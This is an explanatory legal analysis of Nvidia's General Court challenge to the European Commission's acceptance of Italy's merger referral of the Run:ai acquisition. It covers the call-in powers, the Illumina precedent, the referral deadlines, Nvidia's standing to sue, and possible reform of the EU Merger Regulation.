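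Nvidia sued on 10 January 2025, three weeks after the Commission cleared the purchase. The case, *Nvidia v Commission* (T-15/25), is before the General Court. According to the summary in *Case T-15/25* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), Nvidia wants the court to annul the Commission's decision of 31 October 2024, which accepted Italy's request, and to order the Commission to pay Nvidia's legal costs. Nvidia does not challenge the clearance or ask for compensation.

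Nvidia makes two arguments, or *pleas*, and would need to succeed on only one. The first is that Article 22 does not allow a referral based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers", so the Commission breached the Illumina judgment by accepting the AGCM's. The second is that the AGCM missed the deadline for requesting a referral.

Boyce and Crofts (2025), in *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*, reported that the court had allowed Chamber of Progress, a US technology lobby group, to support Nvidia. It also allowed Norway and eight EU countries to support the Commission: Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. Of those eight, only Italy and Latvia appear on the list of countries with call-in powers that Weil published in early 2025, so the other six were defending a referral route that they could not yet use.

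### Did Italy have power over the deal?

The Illumina judgment bars the Commission from accepting a referral from an authority that has no power to examine the merger under its own law. According to White & Case's *Think you are below the radar?*, the Commission believes an authority can still refer a merger that meets its national thresholds or that it can review under a call-in power. The law firm adds that the courts have not yet confirmed the second ground.

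The Commission's reading fits the facts of Run:ai well. Once the AGCM had called in the deal, Nvidia had to notify it. In its statement on the clearance, which EU Reporter reprinted, the Commission described the notification as "required by the Italian Competition Act". The AGCM could then have kept the case and even prohibited the deal. In Illumina, the Court of Justice reasoned that a Commission review under Article 22 replaces a national one. Unlike France with Grail, Italy had a national review of Run:ai to hand over.

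Nvidia's best reply is that it could not predict which authority would review the deal. Weil quotes the Court's requirement that companies be able "easily and quickly to identify to which authority they must turn". When Nvidia announced the purchase in April 2024, it could work out that the deal was large enough for an Italian call-in, but not whether the AGCM would see a concrete risk, whether the AGCM would then keep the case, or whether another country with call-in powers would act first.

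This problem grows as more countries adopt such powers. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, said in June 2026 that nine EU countries had them and another 12 were set to get them in the coming years, which would make 21 of the 27 member states (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). In Illumina, the Court rejected the idea that a worried company could just contact every authority in the EU and the EEA, and a company that has to consider 21 call-in powers is not much better off.

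Still, predictability can't be an absolute requirement of Article 22. Luxembourg has no merger control, so a company can't use a Luxembourg threshold to check whether its deal is safe from a referral. Yet a referral from a country without merger control "undoubtedly falls within the scope of Article 22", according to Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail*. If the article allows that much uncertainty, it is hard to see why it would rule out a call-in power with a size test and a time limit. Nvidia could answer that lawmakers wrote Article 22 for countries like Luxembourg and accepted the uncertainty there, but never agreed to extend it to countries with their own merger thresholds.

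That answer draws on the article's history, which Nvidia also invokes, along with the principle that courts should read exceptions narrowly. Mergers below the EU thresholds normally stay with the member states, and Article 22 is an exception. The principle helps Nvidia if the judges are in real doubt, but it does not settle where the exception ends, and the Court of Justice has already drawn a line at the authority's power under national law.

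### Did the Commission go around the EU legislature?

At the General Court hearing in March 2026, Nvidia argued that the referral was another "unlawful attempt" by the Commission to expand its powers "without legislative intervention" (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). Nvidia said the Commission was "fundamentally wrong" to claim that it could accept referrals based on "qualitative" call-in powers, which depend on an assessment of the deal rather than on figures alone.

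The comparison with Illumina is weaker than Nvidia suggests. In Run:ai the Commission relied on a law that the Italian parliament had passed in 2022, well before Nvidia announced the deal, whereas in 2021 it had extended its reach through its own guidance. The Court of Justice had also said that member states may lower their own turnover thresholds. If Italy lowered its thresholds to zero, it would have power over every merger with a link to Italy and could refer any that met the conditions of Article 22. It is hard to argue that a call-in power, which reaches fewer deals, is a greater threat to the EU legislature.

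Nvidia can point out that the Commission, according to Weil, has been actively encouraging member states to adopt call-in powers. The Commission might therefore obtain from national parliaments, one at a time, a jurisdiction that it would otherwise have to request from the EU legislature. But each parliament is free to refuse, and a call-in power also lets the national authority review deals itself, which is how Italy has mostly used its power.

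### How loosely does Italian law define the power?

"Loosely defined" is a fair description of the requirement of concrete risks to competition, but not of the size test or the six-month limit.

The market share and concentration figures in the AGCM's notice clarify the risk condition, but they are least useful for start-ups. Nvidia can reasonably argue that the notice is vague about deals like its purchase of Run:ai.

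On the other hand, the notice gave Nvidia a fairly specific warning. As Wolters Kluwer explains, the AGCM made clear in February 2024 that it could call in a large multinational's purchase of a company with little or no turnover in Italy. Nvidia announced such a purchase two months later. Nvidia was also probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, so it could not rely on the notice's 30% market-share limit for non-competing companies. It could have sent the AGCM a voluntary communication and received an answer within 60 days of completing it.

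None of this gives a buyer as much certainty as a turnover threshold would. A voluntary communication covers only Italy, and the AGCM can rewrite its own notice, as it has already done. Italy has a good case if the judges require only that a careful company could have foreseen the risk, but if they require fixed figures, even a much better notice would not make the referral lawful.

The judges could also take a middle course and accept referrals only from countries that define their powers clearly enough. Italy might pass such a test, since it has a size condition and published criteria. But the General Court would have to assess each country's law separately, and companies might have to wait for a lawsuit to learn whether a country's power qualified.

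Nvidia's other complaint, that the power is "ex post", matters most when a deal has already closed. The buyer may then have to undo a purchase it had not been told to report. Nvidia was not in that position, because the AGCM called in the deal before it closed.

### Why didn't Nvidia sue in Italy?

At the hearing, the judges asked Nvidia why it had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). Companies can challenge the AGCM's decisions before the regional administrative court in Rome and then appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

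The General Court reviews the acts of EU institutions and does not normally decide whether a national authority applied national law correctly. Any argument that the AGCM had no good evidence of a concrete risk therefore belonged in the Italian courts. Nvidia did not bring a case there, so the General Court may well assume that the call-in was valid.

That assumption would make it harder for Nvidia to challenge how the AGCM used its discretion in this case. It would not defeat Nvidia's main argument that even a valid Italian call-in cannot support a referral under EU law.

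### Was Italy's request too late?

A member state has 15 working days to request a referral. The period starts when the merger is notified, if national law requires notification, and otherwise when the merger is "made known" to the member state. Italy's request of 30 September 2024 was on time if the period started on or after 9 September.

In the Official Journal of the European Union, this plea takes up a single sentence, with no indication of the date from which Nvidia counts. There are three obvious candidates:

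| The period starts when | Was Italy on time? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia announces the deal (April 2024) | No, the period ended in May |
| The AGCM calls in the deal | Only if it did so on or after 9 September |
| Nvidia notifies the AGCM | Yes, if it did so on or after 9 September |

The announcement is the least likely starting point for the referral deadline. In its 2022 ruling on Illumina, the General Court held that a merger is "made known" only when the authority receives enough information to make a first assessment of whether the conditions for a referral are met. A press release would rarely contain that much. The Court of Justice later set the ruling aside for other reasons, without settling this point.

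The period may more plausibly have begun on the date of the call-in. By then, the AGCM must have found concrete risks to competition, an assessment much like the one that Article 22 requires. Nvidia then had 30 days to notify, so several weeks may have passed between the call-in and the notification. If the AGCM called in the deal in August, for example, and the period began that day, Italy made its referral too late.

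However, the wording of Article 22 favours the Commission. The "made known" rule applies only when no notification is required, and Italian law required one as soon as the AGCM asked for it. The Commission can answer both pleas in much the same way, by saying that the call-in gave Italy power over the merger and made the notification compulsory. Nvidia has to argue that the notification should not count because Italian law did not require one when the AGCM first learned of the deal.

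If the 15-day period starts before the notification, an authority may have to request a referral before it has seen the companies' filing. If it starts with the notification, the authority largely controls its own deadline, and the limit would do little to protect the companies from a late review. For example, if a deal closed on 1 March, the AGCM could call it in at the end of August, receive the notification at the end of September and refer it to the Commission in the second half of October, more than seven months after the closing.

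### Why sue over a deal that went through?

Foo (2025) reported in *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai* that the lawsuit has no effect on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. This may be an obstacle for Nvidia, because the EU courts will hear a challenge only if the applicant has an *interest* in it, meaning it would gain something from winning. The rule keeps the courts from spending time on questions that no longer matter to anyone involved.

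An annulment could not undo the weeks Nvidia spent waiting for the Commission, so Nvidia pointed to its other deals. According to Boyce, it told the judges that the Commission's position on call-in powers affected all its current and future transactions.

This claim is plausible because Nvidia's worldwide turnover is so high that any company it buys meets the size condition for an Italian call-in, and it keeps buying companies. Besides its pending purchase of Hugging Face, Nvidia has been in talks with Reflection AI, which makes open AI models, about a takeover or a larger investment, as Stan reported in October 2026. The EU courts have accepted in other cases that a company can have an interest in preventing an unlawful act from happening again, though this would be harder to show for a company that had made only one acquisition.

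There is also a practical reason to let Nvidia sue. If clearance always ended a company's legal interest in suing, the Commission could accept a doubtful referral, delay the deal for months, clear it and never have to defend the referral in court.

### What would change if the Commission won?

A win for the Commission would confirm that a call-in power is enough for a referral. Countries without one would have more reason to adopt it, since they could then refer mergers to the Commission as well as review them themselves. But Nvidia could appeal the General Court's judgment to the Court of Justice, as Illumina did successfully.

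Companies would then need to check call-in rules across much of the EU before a sensitive deal. The law professor Alan Riley warned that differences between national powers could make reviews fragmented, unpredictable and expensive, according to Wolters Kluwer. Companies might notify several authorities just in case, which would also take up the authorities' time. Riley suggested that the authorities jointly publish a notice on how they would use Article 22 against killer acquisitions. The notice would be useful if the Commission won, but it could not make such referrals valid if the courts found them unlawful.

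Gray sees call-in powers as "pro-business", because Ireland and other countries introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. Boyce reported that Ireland reviewed about 100 mergers in 2025, and that Gray expected about half as many to need a review under the thresholds due to take effect on 1 July 2026. The Dutch authority has considered a similar plan, which Weil says would raise turnover thresholds by a third and add a call-in power for deals in which one company has turnover of, say, €30 million and the other has none. For most companies, fewer compulsory filings may well be worth a small risk of a call-in. The trade-off is worse for a company like Nvidia, which is a likely target for call-ins and can easily afford routine filings.

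### What would change if Nvidia won?

If Nvidia won on jurisdiction, Italy would keep its call-in power but could no longer use it to pass deals to the Commission. The AGCM would have to review the next deal like Run:ai itself. Other countries could call in the same deal, and Gray warned that several authorities would then review it at different times, which would be a "huge headache".

If Italy, Ireland and Denmark all called in the purchase of an AI start-up, the buyer would have to meet three sets of deadlines and might have to offer three sets of promises about the same software. One authority could prohibit the deal even if the other two cleared it. A referral reduces this risk, although countries that do not join it can still review the deal themselves.

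The risk of such overlaps is mostly theoretical so far. Gray also said that, apart from Italy, nearly every country with a call-in power had used it only once. Overlapping reviews would become more likely if 21 countries had these powers, especially for large technology companies that sell the same products everywhere.

Some countries might respond by requiring companies to notify deals, rather than choosing which ones to call in. In January 2025 the French authority consulted on three options, according to Weil: a call-in power with both numerical and qualitative criteria, compulsory notification for companies with significant market power, and reliance on the ordinary rules against anticompetitive conduct. Compulsory notification would be easier to defend under the Illumina judgment, because companies would know in advance that they had to file. If Nvidia wins its case, some countries could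 therefore require it to report every acquisition, however small.

A win on the deadline alone would change much less. Authorities could still refer mergers they had called in, but would have to do so sooner. If the period started with the call-in, the AGCM could not safely wait for the companies' notification, because the companies have 30 days to file and the AGCM has only 15 working days to request a referral.

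### Could the EU change the regulation instead?

The EU could settle the jurisdiction question by amending the EU Merger Regulation. Weil expects that another major defeat for the Commission would increase calls for this. It identifies two options, which are to lower the EU thresholds or to rewrite Article 22 to expressly allow referrals of below-threshold mergers in specific circumstances.

Lower thresholds would do little to capture acquisitions of start-ups like Run:ai as long as at least two companies must have substantial EU turnover. To capture them, the EU would have to drop that requirement or add another test, such as the price of the deal. In *Dynamism and Politics in EU Merger Control*, Tzanaki argues that the EU's reliance on high turnover thresholds created a "jurisdictional gap" that does not exist in the United States.

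Rewriting Article 22 would deal with the problem more directly. Lawmakers could state that a call-in power is enough for a referral, set a maximum time after closing and specify when the 15 working days begin. That would answer Nvidia's complaint about the EU legislature and much of its complaint about predictability.

Changing the regulation is politically difficult because it rests mainly on a treaty article that requires a unanimous vote in the Council, so one government could block the change. The support of eight member states in the Nvidia case is far from enough. The unanimity requirement helps explain why the Commission has preferred to work through national call-in powers.

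The Commission is already revising its merger policy, but the revision does not solve this problem. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported in September 2026 that major reforms, including new merger guidelines, were due by the end of the year. Such guidelines explain how the Commission judges the mergers it reviews, but they cannot give it the power to review more mergers.
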